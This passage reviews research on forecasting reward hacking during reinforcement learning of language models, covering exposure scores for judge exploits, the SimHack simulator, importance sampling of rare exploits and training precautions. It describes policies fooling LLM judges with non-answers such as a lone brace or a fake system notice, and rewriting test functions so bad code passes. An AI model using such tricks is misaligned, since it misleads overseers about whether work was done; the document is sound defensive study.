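Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer auditing a judge can better predict which exploit a policy will find from exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, than from how often the judge accepts each exploit. The exploits were 14 kinds of non-answer that judges sometimes mark as correct, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a statement in French that the answer is right. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and answered mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward.

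Without fine-tuning, this policy almost never produces such answers. The researchers found 19 among 174,760 responses, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts every one. They therefore fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of these with exploits. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. These percentages rotated across three versions of the policy, so every exploit was rare in one version and common in another, while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. Without this step, propensity and false-positive rate might have risen together, for example because judges accept formats that policies tend to use.

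Before each run, they submitted every exploit to the judge on 471 problems to measure the judge's false-positive rate. They also drew 4,000 responses from the fine-tuned policy, about 5% as many as a training run uses, to measure its propensity for each exploit. They then carried out 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls without planted exploits. They counted an exploit as having taken hold once its accepted share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

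Exploits took hold in 12 runs. The last column below covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the chance that a score ranks an exploit that took hold above one that did not.

| Score | Runs in which the top-ranked exploit took hold first | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

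The false-positive rate separates dangerous exploits from harmless ones almost as well as exposure does, because most of the 14 exploits are harmless with most judges. It is much worse than exposure at choosing among the dangerous ones. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was no help, ranking only 37.9% of pairs correctly. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model its developers built it from, with an accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in only one.

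The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned policies, and exploits had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six later runs provide a better test. Each had its own starting policy with two planted exploits, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted different first exploits, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six runs.

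Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers support the same two factors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that the harm from rewarding a particular word depends mainly on how often the policy initially uses the word and how strongly its use correlates with correct answers. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled arithmetic tasks, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. Rewarding the opening word "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a false reward that arrived only half the time.

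But the number of rewarded errors does not always predict how much damage they do. In another experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used a verifier that accepted numbers close to the right answer. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer, lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the trained model worse. A one-sided range probably pushes the model in a consistent direction, whereas errors on both sides partly cancel.

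Exposure also omits what the policy would have earned by answering normally. This explains the one failed prediction among the four runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit by rule. The judge accepted the exploit they expected to win 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so switching to the exploit hardly paid. A better score is

p̂ · (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

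where p̂ is the propensity, FPR is the false-positive rate and q₀ is the share of all starting responses that the judge accepts. The score is the exploit's expected advantage under GRPO multiplied by how often the policy produces it. It ranked pairs correctly 99.3% of the time. It also ranked the first exploit at the top in all 12 main runs and all six later ones, although it missed the same blocked run as exposure.

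This score explains much of the earlier finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of early responses to easy ones. A rewarded exploit therefore scored about 0.8 above its group's average on hard problems but less than 0.4 above it on easy ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the ratio between these margins only from about 2.2 to about 2.6, so most of the difference comes from accepted honest answers raising the group's average. The researchers did not train without the division to confirm this.

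### How long the first exploit takes

Across the 12 first exploits, Lyu and colleagues fitted the relationship

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

where t is the step of onset and x is the exposure. An exposure of 2 predicts onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 at about step 67. The slope of −1.03 means that halving exposure roughly doubles the wait. Individual runs vary a good deal around the line, so a 90% prediction window runs from about half the predicted step to almost twice as late.

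A simple explanation is that an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, and exposure is the initial rate at which those examples occur. The number varied widely among the first exploits, from 234 to 804 rewarded responses before onset. The rate also changed. As training reinforced each exploit, its average rate of reward rose to between 1.2 and 2.6 times its initial exposure.

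The slope is close to what plain policy gradient predicts, which is an escape time that grows as 1/p₀ for a starting share p₀. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a form of the equations in which training lowers the reciprocal of an exploit's probability at a nearly constant rate while the exploit is rare. The escape time therefore depends on how large that reciprocal is at the start.

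However, the predicted slope is exactly −1 only for very rare exploits. In this experiment, onset requires a rise of just five percentage points, and many exploits started at 1% or more. Suppose the judge always accepts two exploits that start at 1% and 4%. Under plain policy gradient, the rarer one should take about 5.6 times as long to rise by five points, giving a slope of −1.2. Under the replicator equation, in which delay depends on log(1/p₀), it should take about 2.1 times as long, giving a slope of −0.5. The measured slope lies between these two, somewhat nearer to plain policy gradient.

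Lyu and colleagues also tried a score based on the logarithmic delay. Its correlation with the order of onsets had an absolute value of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for exposure. This favours the proportional delay, but 14 onsets are too few to be decisive. Including the two exploits that took hold later in a run changes the slope to −0.88. Differences in exposure came from both propensity and the false-positive rate, so the slope does not isolate the effect of rarity.

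The relationship can differ in other training settings. In Prime Intellect's runs, each doubling of a fairly common word's starting rate shortened the time to takeoff by only about three to five steps. The slope between the words "midnight" and "forgotten" was about −0.3, even though both started in more than 1% of responses, as many of the planted exploits did. The experiments differ in model, reward and learning rate, and Prime Intellect measured the time for a word to reach half of all responses. A developer would therefore need to refit the line before using it to predict onset in another setting.

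Changing the update rule does not necessarily remove the delay. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) study a rule that gives less weight to responses that score below average, especially unlikely ones. In their three-option example, plain policy gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to escape a bad start, and the new rule escaped much faster. For a limiting version of the rule, they prove a bound on escape time that depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the dominant option is than the best one. But the bound also includes the reciprocal of the combined probability of all the other options. If an exploit is the only better option, making it ten times rarer can still make the escape about ten times slower.

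The fitted line gave useful forecasts in new runs. Onset fell inside the 90% window in all nine of the blocked or two-exploit runs whose first exploit Lyu and colleagues had predicted correctly. However, onset came early in all six two-exploit runs, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. The first exploit may have grown faster in these runs than in those used for the fit because fewer planted exploits were competing.

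Extending the same line to the original policy, before anyone planted exploits, would put onset beyond step 10,000. This extrapolates to an exposure about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that took hold first in a run, and it assumes that both factors stay fixed until growth begins, which they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. As a policy improves, its mistakes may become harder to detect, so a false-positive rate measured at the start could underestimate the rate later in a long run.

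Another possible predictor of timing is how often a rewarded habit accompanies good work. In six runs with planted judge biases, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this association over the first 60 steps. The habit took hold by step 116 in the three runs with the strongest association and after step 300 in the other three. Training on the real task may have spread the habit before the bias had much effect, as in trait hitchhiking. The measurement needs data from the start of a run, so it cannot be used to choose between runs before they begin.

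### The first exploit may not be the last

Exposure predicts the first exploit to take hold, but another may replace it. In one of the two-exploit runs, the lone opening brace had an initial exposure of 4.33 and took hold at step 40, while "Thought process:" had an initial exposure of 1.46 and took hold at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and the brace on 69%.

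At the start, most responses in a group fail, so both exploits score above the group average, and the one the policy produces more often gets more reinforcement. Once the brace makes up most of a group, the average approaches 69%, and only an exploit that passes more often than that can become more common. The false-positive rate then matters more than the starting propensity.

Lyu and colleagues saw a later exploit take hold in six runs, and in all six it had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. In another run, the policy had stopped producing the exploit that the judge accepted more often, and the first exploit remained dominant. A developer planning a long run should therefore look beyond the exploit ranked highest for exposure, because blocking it could leave another that the judge accepts more often.

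### Simulating a run before paying for it

Deng and colleagues instead consider a developer who already knows that the environment has a loophole and wants to know which training recipe will run longest before hacking dominates. A recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

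To study this, they collected 325 runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and 75,399 steps, an average of about 230 per run. The models had 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy could replace the function that tested its program. In 20 others, it could store answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

Their simulator, SimHack, stores three probabilities for each prompt: that the policy solves the problem, hacks it or does anything else. It does not contain a language model. The starting values come from sampling the untrained policy, with 1,024 responses per prompt in most experiments. Each simulated step has two parts.

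The simulator first draws random outcomes. If the recipe uses 16 responses to a prompt and each has a 5% chance of being a hack, the draw might contain no hacks, one or several. Repeated simulations therefore differ, as real training runs do.

It then changes the probabilities in response to those outcomes. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of each behaviour on each prompt, measured against the "anything else" category. Apart from some smoothing, the update is

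Δ ← Δ + η(A · Δ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. The simulator recalculates A and b at every step from the sampled outcomes, each weighted by its reward relative to the other responses to the same prompt, much as in GRPO. The term b adds a new push towards or away from a behaviour, while A amplifies or weakens shifts that have already occurred. For example, suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, hacks it 1% of the time and fails otherwise. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of hacking and changes nothing else, the hack rate on that problem rises to about 7%.

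A hack on one prompt can also change behaviour on others, so the simulator has two short lists of numbers for each prompt. One represents how strongly its outcomes affect other prompts, and the other represents how strongly their outcomes affect it. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few reference runs by making the simulated probabilities match the behaviour observed at each step. They can then simulate a new training recipe many times on an ordinary processor.

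For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all using the same recipe, and used it to predict runs of the larger model under eight recipes. They compared its forecasts with real runs and with a simple alternative, which was to train the larger model five times on the target recipe and use the results to predict five more runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
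| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation of onset across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much from run to run that a median of five is unreliable, whereas SimHack's forecast uses 100 simulated runs. Its advantage almost disappears in the last row, which gives the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. That step matters most to a developer who wants to stop safely before hacking begins.

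The average also includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, on which both methods had zero error, probably because hacking seldom became dominant within the run. Deng and colleagues count a run that never reaches onset as reaching it at the last step, so any method that predicts no onset gets a perfect score on such a run. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still well below the 26.9% for the five real runs.

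They next used the simulator to compare several orders they had designed for presenting the prompts, then tested the four most promising in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. However, the ordinary orders included one that put the most hackable prompts first and one that put the easiest first, which led to relatively early hacking. A comparison with random order alone would better measure what a developer could expect to gain.

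The rate of correct solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms with the chosen orders. Some of this increase may reflect the longer time for honest learning. Delaying hacking is still useful if someone stops the run before it starts, but it doesn't close the loophole.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the reference runs used less compute than trying three recipes once each on the larger model. This comparison excludes the initial sampling, which is needed only once for each starting policy.

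### Why the starting hack rate was a poor guide

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach onset. This is compatible with the exposure study, which compares exploits within one run, where they all share the same learning rate, prompts and number of responses. The initial hacking rate cannot distinguish two recipes that start from the same policy, even if one has twice the learning rate of the other.

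The definition of a hack also differs. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts as hacks, such as a rewritten test function that would accept bad code but still rejects the policy's own program. A failed attempt earns no reward for passing, so training does not reinforce it as a success. Wu and Tang's policies made many such attempts in their first ten steps. A policy can therefore have a high initial hacking rate but low exposure.

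Some exploits also spread more easily than others. In the runs where the policy could see the example tests, far more programs at first passed the examples because of ordinary mistakes than by storing the answers, but the stored-answer programs came to dominate. SimHack ranks prompts by how much a hack on them raises hacking elsewhere, and its top prompt had produced a program that returned fixed answers for three particular inputs. Neither the initial hacking rate nor exposure directly measures how easily an exploit spreads.

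Competition from honest solutions could also explain a late onset, since a policy that hacks more often at first may also solve more problems. SimHack includes this competition because it tracks correct solutions separately. The score that compares an exploit's acceptance rate with the average also accounts for it, but exposure does not. Calculating both scores for the starting policies in these 325 runs and comparing them with the simulator would be informative. Deng and colleagues report only that the initial hacking rate is insufficient.

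The studies agree that more responses per step increase exposure to exploits, and Deng and colleagues found that drawing more responses per prompt could make onset earlier. But Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step in every run, so they did not test whether doubling that number would halve the time to onset. The reduction may be smaller, because training usually averages over a batch, so doubling the number of responses makes a rare exploit more likely to appear but halves the weight of each example.

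### Estimating rates too low to observe

Both forecasts start from the policy's current behaviour, which is hard to measure for rare exploits. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general approach, which is to sample from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then reweight each result to correct for the change.

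For example, suppose the policy begins its reasoning with a certain opening once in a million attempts, and then produces an exploit half the time. The true exploit rate by this route is 0.5 in a million. If researchers instead sample from a source that produces the opening in one attempt in ten, they see an exploit in about 5% of samples. This source makes the opening 100,000 times too common, so they weight each exploit by 1/100,000. The weighted average is again 0.5 in a million, but a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

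EleutherAI applied this method to openings of a model's reasoning. For an opening y, the estimate is the average of

E · p(y) / q(y)

where E is 1 if the completed response is an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the model under study would write the opening, and q(y) is the probability that the source would. To be useful, the source needs openings that lead to exploits and that the model might plausibly write itself.

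EleutherAI took the openings from a copy of the model fine-tuned on questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When allowed to reason, the copy still produced exploits about 34% of the time. Its reasoning stayed close in style to the original model's because the fine-tuning did not train it directly. Given 45-word openings from the copy, the original model went on to exploit the problem 13.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude led to exploits only 0.9% of the time and were far less natural to the original model.

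They checked the estimates against rates measured directly from thousands of responses. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned on other types of exploit, as in the experiment described earlier.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At early checkpoints, the estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low. They became reasonably accurate only when exploits were already common enough to count directly. Even then the method is noisy, because a few successful samples with very large weights can determine the whole result. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a true rate.

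The early estimates are too low because the copied model's openings usually contain reasoning about how to exploit the problem, whereas most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in bad code. The formula is correct on average for any source that can produce every opening, but a limited sample will nearly always miss the kinds of opening that the source rarely produces.

An error this large would make a forecast of onset badly wrong. If delay is proportional to 1/p₀, an estimated rate that is 100,000 times too low makes the predicted onset 100,000 times too late. If delay depends on log(1/p₀), the error in the first row of the table would make the predicted onset only about 2.4 times too late. The evidence from rare exploits favours the proportional relationship, which is more sensitive to errors in the rate.

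EleutherAI had more success with trends. It measured how quickly the estimated rate rose over the first few checkpoints and used this to predict whether each type of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of responses. By about checkpoint 14, these trends separated all six cases that did from all ten that did not. Tracking the probability of example exploits written without any reasoning did no better than chance. The probability of one fixed text takes little compute to track, but it may be an unreliable early signal, at least for models that reason before answering.

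However, the perfect separation came from an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases involved models not trained on exploits, so the test mostly measured whether the method could distinguish the exploit-trained model from the others. Only two were exploit types that stayed rare in the exploit-trained model. All of the training was supervised fine-tuning, and EleutherAI has not tested whether the trends predict exploits during reinforcement learning.

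*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each of many prompts, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to predict how often prompts with even higher probabilities will appear in a larger set. This method successfully predicted behaviours that had not appeared during testing. It applies to a finished model given more prompts, whereas a training forecast must also predict how the model will change.

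### What the three methods can forecast

The methods suit different stages of planning. Exposure is the least resource-intensive way to decide which known loophole to close first. SimHack can compare training recipes when a loophole may remain open. Importance sampling is the only method aimed at exploits too rare to sample directly, but its numerical estimates are not yet reliable enough to use as inputs to the other two.

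| | Exposure | SimHack | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Which exploit takes hold first, and when | When hacks reach half of responses | Whether a rare exploit is becoming more common |
| Needed beforehand | A list of exploits and samples from the policy | Reference runs and samples on the same pool of prompts | Example exploits and several checkpoints |
| Tested on | Planted exploits in 300-step runs | Coding loopholes in runs of about 230 steps on average | Supervised fine-tuning |
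| Best result | First exploit correct in all 12 main runs and six later ones | Average error of 11.3% in median onset | Perfect separation of six cases from ten on an easy test |
| Main weakness | Later takeovers, and uncertain timing elsewhere | Little advantage in predicting early onsets | Early rates up to 100,000 times too low |

None of these tests covers thousands of steps. Deng and colleagues showed that their simulator can transfer to a larger model, a new prompt order and different training settings, but they did not show that it transfers from short runs to much longer ones. Small errors in the simulator's update could build up over a long simulation, and a late exploit could involve behaviour that never appeared in the reference runs.

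All three methods also require someone to already know about the exploit or have runs in which it appears. Lyu and colleagues can calculate exposure only for patterns on their list. EleutherAI needs example exploits to train the copied model, and acknowledges that a policy may find others that nobody is monitoring. It did predict types of exploit that its main model had not trained on, but the copy that supplied the openings had trained on them.

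In SimHack, the limitation comes from the update. Any response that its detectors do not recognize as a hack or a correct solution goes into the "anything else" category, which does not push the policy in any direction. If the policy discovered a new way to make the tests accept bad code, real training would reinforce it from the first success, but in the simulation it could never spread.

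## What a fitted curve says about a longer run

Suppose a developer has trained a policy for 300 steps and has the budget for 10,000. Gold reward has risen smoothly, and a sample of responses contains no exploits. The developer has no list of likely exploits and no earlier runs in which one appeared, so the forecasting methods above don't apply. The developer can only extrapolate from the curve, and how useful that is depends on which account of reward hacking is right.

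### Locating the peak from early measurements

Under the gradual account, the developer fits α and β to the gold reward measured so far, calculates the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), and stops before reaching it. In the earlier example, α was 1, β was 0.3 and d grew by 0.01 per step, which put the peak at step 1,031. Because β is inside the exponential, the percentage error in the peak is roughly α/β times the percentage error in β, which is a little over three times in this example.

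| Fitted β | Gold reward at step 300 | Predicted peak | Predicted gold reward at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2.21 | Step 2,373 | −11 |
| 0.27 | 2.11 | Step 1,493 | −24 |
| 0.30 | 2.01 | Step 1,031 | −38 |
| 0.33 | 1.91 | Step 762 | −52 |
| 0.36 | 1.81 | Step 592 | −66 |

Neighbouring rows differ by only 0.1 at step 300. If gold scores have a variance of 1, an average over 400 responses has a standard error of 0.05. If a developer scores 400 responses at each of steps 100 and 300, then fits both coefficients to the two averages, the 95% range for the peak is about step 490 to step 2,170. With 10,000 responses at each step, the range narrows to about 890 to 1,200.

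Stopping too early also loses less reward than stopping too late. Stopping at step 490 would give up 17% of the peak gold reward, while stopping at step 2,170 would give up 46%. It makes sense to stop somewhat before the estimated peak.

The last column is much less reliable. Gao and colleagues confirmed an advance prediction over an increase in d of only about 30%, compared with a 33-fold increase here. The gradual account can give a useful estimate of when to stop training, but it can't reliably predict gold reward at step 10,000.

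### Adding exploits to the curve

A simple model can combine both accounts:

R(t) = d(α − β log d) − Σ Lₖ · 1[t ≥ Tₖ]

Here d is the policy's distance from its starting point at step t, Tₖ is the step at which exploit k begins, and Lₖ is the gold reward lost to it. The term 1[t ≥ Tₖ] is 0 before step Tₖ and 1 from then on. The model assumes that each exploit takes over instantly and that the losses are additive. Real takeovers last some number of steps, and losses may not be additive when exploits compete for the same responses.

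Before the first onset, the sum is zero and the smooth term accounts for the whole curve. The first 300 steps can therefore give good estimates of α and β, but they show only that every Tₖ is later than step 300 and give no information about Lₖ.

Two verifiers might give identical scores except that one accepts a certain trick. If one run trains against each, with the same random seed, the runs will be identical, update by update, until the policy first writes that trick. No curve-fitting method could tell them apart before then.

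Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws "may break down" if policies actively manipulate the proxy. Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating visible trends is "insufficient to catch all instances of reward hacking". The combined model suggests that a policy can also break the trend through random sampling, without actively manipulating the proxy.

### What 300 clean steps rule out

A clean run still provides some evidence if the *hazard*, the chance of an onset at the next step, is constant. With a hazard of h, the probability of n clean steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when h is about 3/n, so n clean steps put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the hazard.

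Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it puts an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced. The rule also works for subgroups, but the limit is higher because they have fewer patients. Similarly, if a training run divides its prompts equally among ten environments, each environment gets only 30 steps' worth of responses in 300 steps.

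For the whole run, 300 clean steps limit the hazard to 1% per step. At that rate, an onset would have a 10% chance of occurring within about 10 more steps and a 50% chance within 69, and it would be almost certain by step 10,000. The true hazard could be far lower, but the clean steps alone can't rule out 1%.

To turn the limit into a forecast, the developer must decide how plausible each hazard was beforehand. If all values were equally plausible, the chance that the next m steps are also clean is

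n / (n + m)

After 300 clean steps, this gives a 50% chance of reaching step 600 without an onset and a 3% chance of reaching step 10,000. A developer with good reason to trust the verifier would start with a more optimistic assumption and get higher probabilities.

Engineers face the same problem with safety-critical software. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) cite the result that a system with no failures in x hours of realistic testing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another x hours. They found that a good record from similar products increased confidence only modestly.

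Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why smooth extrapolation works poorly for software. Software usually fails from a specific, non-obvious combination of events, whereas a mechanical part may fail from too much stress. An exploit resembles a software fault in that it requires a particular response to trigger a particular weakness in the verifier.

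Ten clean runs of 300 steps provide 3,000 clean steps, which reduces the upper limit on the hazard to 0.1% per step. But none of these runs shows how a policy behaves after step 300, so the limit may not apply to the rest of a long run if the hazard rises as the policy changes.

### An exploit used once in a million responses

Suppose the policy produces an exploit once in a million responses and the verifier accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the run averages about 0.00015 rewarded exploits per step. There is a 95% chance that the first 300 steps contain no rewarded exploit, but a 78% chance that at least one appears by step 10,000.

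The exploit's chance of taking over is lower than 78%, because one reward rarely starts a takeover. The first exploits in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues earned hundreds of rewards before onset. In this example, the average wait for the first reward is about 6,500 steps. Takeover would require about 13,000 steps on average if every reward doubled the exploit's propensity, and about 72,000 if every reward raised it by 10%.

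A late onset therefore seems more likely to result from rising propensity than from a lucky sample. For example, as the policy gets better at programming, it may become more likely to write code that interferes with a test runner, even if it has never earned a reward for doing so. If this raised the propensity tenfold every 1,000 steps (an invented rate), the first 300 steps would still have a 94% chance of containing no rewarded example, almost the same as before. But Lyu and colleagues observed between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, and the total would reach 234 by about step 3,550 and 804 by about step 4,080. Reinforcement from those rewards would make this happen sooner.

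This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, because none of the long runs described earlier tracked such a rare exploit from the start. Propensity could also fall if honest solutions displace the behaviour that leads to the exploit. Either way, the gold curve over the first 300 steps would look the same.

Measuring probabilities can provide more information than counting clean steps. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Going from 300 steps to 10,000 increases the number of responses only 33-fold, compared with the paper's 100-fold increase in queries. But the method applies to a fixed model, so it could only estimate the risk that a known exploit is already present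 at step 300 but has not yet been sampled.

### Predictable compute scaling

Some reinforcement learning curves do extrapolate well over thousands of steps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the average reward R at a given amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the level at which reward settles, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply reward rises. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve predicted a final reward of 0.645. When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps, the results followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers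 usually fit to pretraining results, had predicted perfect scores from the same data.

This success concerns proxy reward, measured as the average reward on 1,000 held-out problems graded by automatic checkers. As in NVIDIA's long run, held-out problems would not expose a policy that had learned to fool the checkers. The proxy may be close to true correctness for mathematics problems with one final answer, but a smooth curve is much weaker evidence of correctness for programs that only have to pass a set of tests.

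The sigmoid also never falls when A is greater than R₀, so it couldn't represent a later decline even if a developer fitted it to gold reward. If a new exploit took over, proxy reward might rise above the fitted curve, so an unexpected improvement would be worth investigating.

When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, performance on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while reward on the held-out problems continued to rise. This could reflect specialization in the training problems rather than reward hacking, but either way, a curve fitted to the held-out rewards would not have shown that benchmark performance had stalled.

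The fits work best for training methods that have already proved stable. The initial GRPO-like method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were reaching the length limit. Khatri and colleagues changed several parts of the method before attempting the longest runs. They usually excluded the early phase from their fits, about the first 1,000 steps in most runs, so a 300-step run would often end before producing any data they would fit.

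Other evidence suggests that a close fit may not identify the right curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on both mathematics and programming. They fitted the first 200 steps with the same sigmoid and with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range.

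The log-linear and sigmoid predictions diverged when training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run followed the log-linear prediction more closely, while the mixed run began to level off on several tests, as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable overall for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. If scores rise by 4 points with each doubling, the log-linear law predicts a gain of 20 points over a 33-fold extension from step 300 to step 10,000, whereas a sigmoid near its plateau might predict almost none.

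Cheng and colleagues also explain why both formulas fit so well. They prove that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability towards strategies that work, either formula closely approximates a sufficiently short part of the reward curve. An excellent fit to a short run therefore gives little reason to prefer one formula's forecast over the other's.

### Precautions under each account

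If failure is gradual, the natural precautions are to limit how far the policy can move and to stop near the predicted peak. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the useful KL budget, which is about 13.3 nats for 300,000 preference comparisons that are all relevant to every prompt.

By the earlier calculation of the KL distance a takeover requires, that budget would let an exploit that starts in one in a million responses grow to about 97% of responses. Keeping the exploit below 10% of responses would require a budget of about 1.1 nats, which would give up about 70% of the maximum possible gain. A KL budget suited to gradual decline is therefore a poor defence against a takeover.

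Early stopping gives the policy fewer chances to find an exploit, but under the sudden account there is no peak before which training is safe. Auditing the verifier addresses the cause more directly, because auditors can test tricks that the policy has not yet written. If a verifier rejects a trick on all 471 problems in an audit like the one by Lyu and colleagues, its false-positive rate for that trick is at most about 0.6% on problems of that kind, by the rule of three. For the one-in-a-million exploit, that result would reduce the estimated exposure almost a hundredfold, whereas 300 clean training steps would reveal almost nothing. However, the audit covers only the tricks that auditors think to submit.

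A held-out grader, which scores responses but never affects training, can catch other exploits once they have begun to spread. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it. But the developer has to sample often. Khatri and colleagues evaluated their runs every 100 steps, and in that time an exploit whose log-odds rise by 0.1 per step can go from 0.7% to 99.3% of responses.

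After finding an exploit, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the environment, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Frequent checkpoints limit how much training the developer loses by going back. The repair may introduce a new weakness, so the exploit-free steps before it are weaker evidence about the repaired environment.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns if developers find the most common exploits first. Littlewood and Strigini describe this pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

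| Precaution | If quality declines gradually | If the policy may find a new exploit |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | Keeps the policy near the peak | Leaves room for a takeover unless it is very small |
| Early stopping | Avoids most of the decline | Reduces the number of chances to find the exploit |
| Verifier audit | Helps less when errors are small and varied | Finds known tricks before the policy does |
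| Held-out grader | Helps to locate the peak | Detects an exploit after it begins to spread |
| Checkpoints and rollback | Allow the developer to keep the best version | Limit the work lost to a takeover |

A developer who still wants to reach step 10,000 can extend the run in stages and check it thoroughly after each one. Under the earlier assumption that all hazards were equally plausible, a clean run has a 91% chance of staying clean through a 10% extension. Getting from step 300 to step 10,000 takes 37 such extensions, and the chance of completing them all without an onset is still only 3%. Working in stages gives the developer regular opportunities to find an exploit and return to a clean checkpoint, but it does not make an exploit less likely. The first extension would be 30 steps and the last about 900, so later stages would each need several checks to catch a fast takeover.
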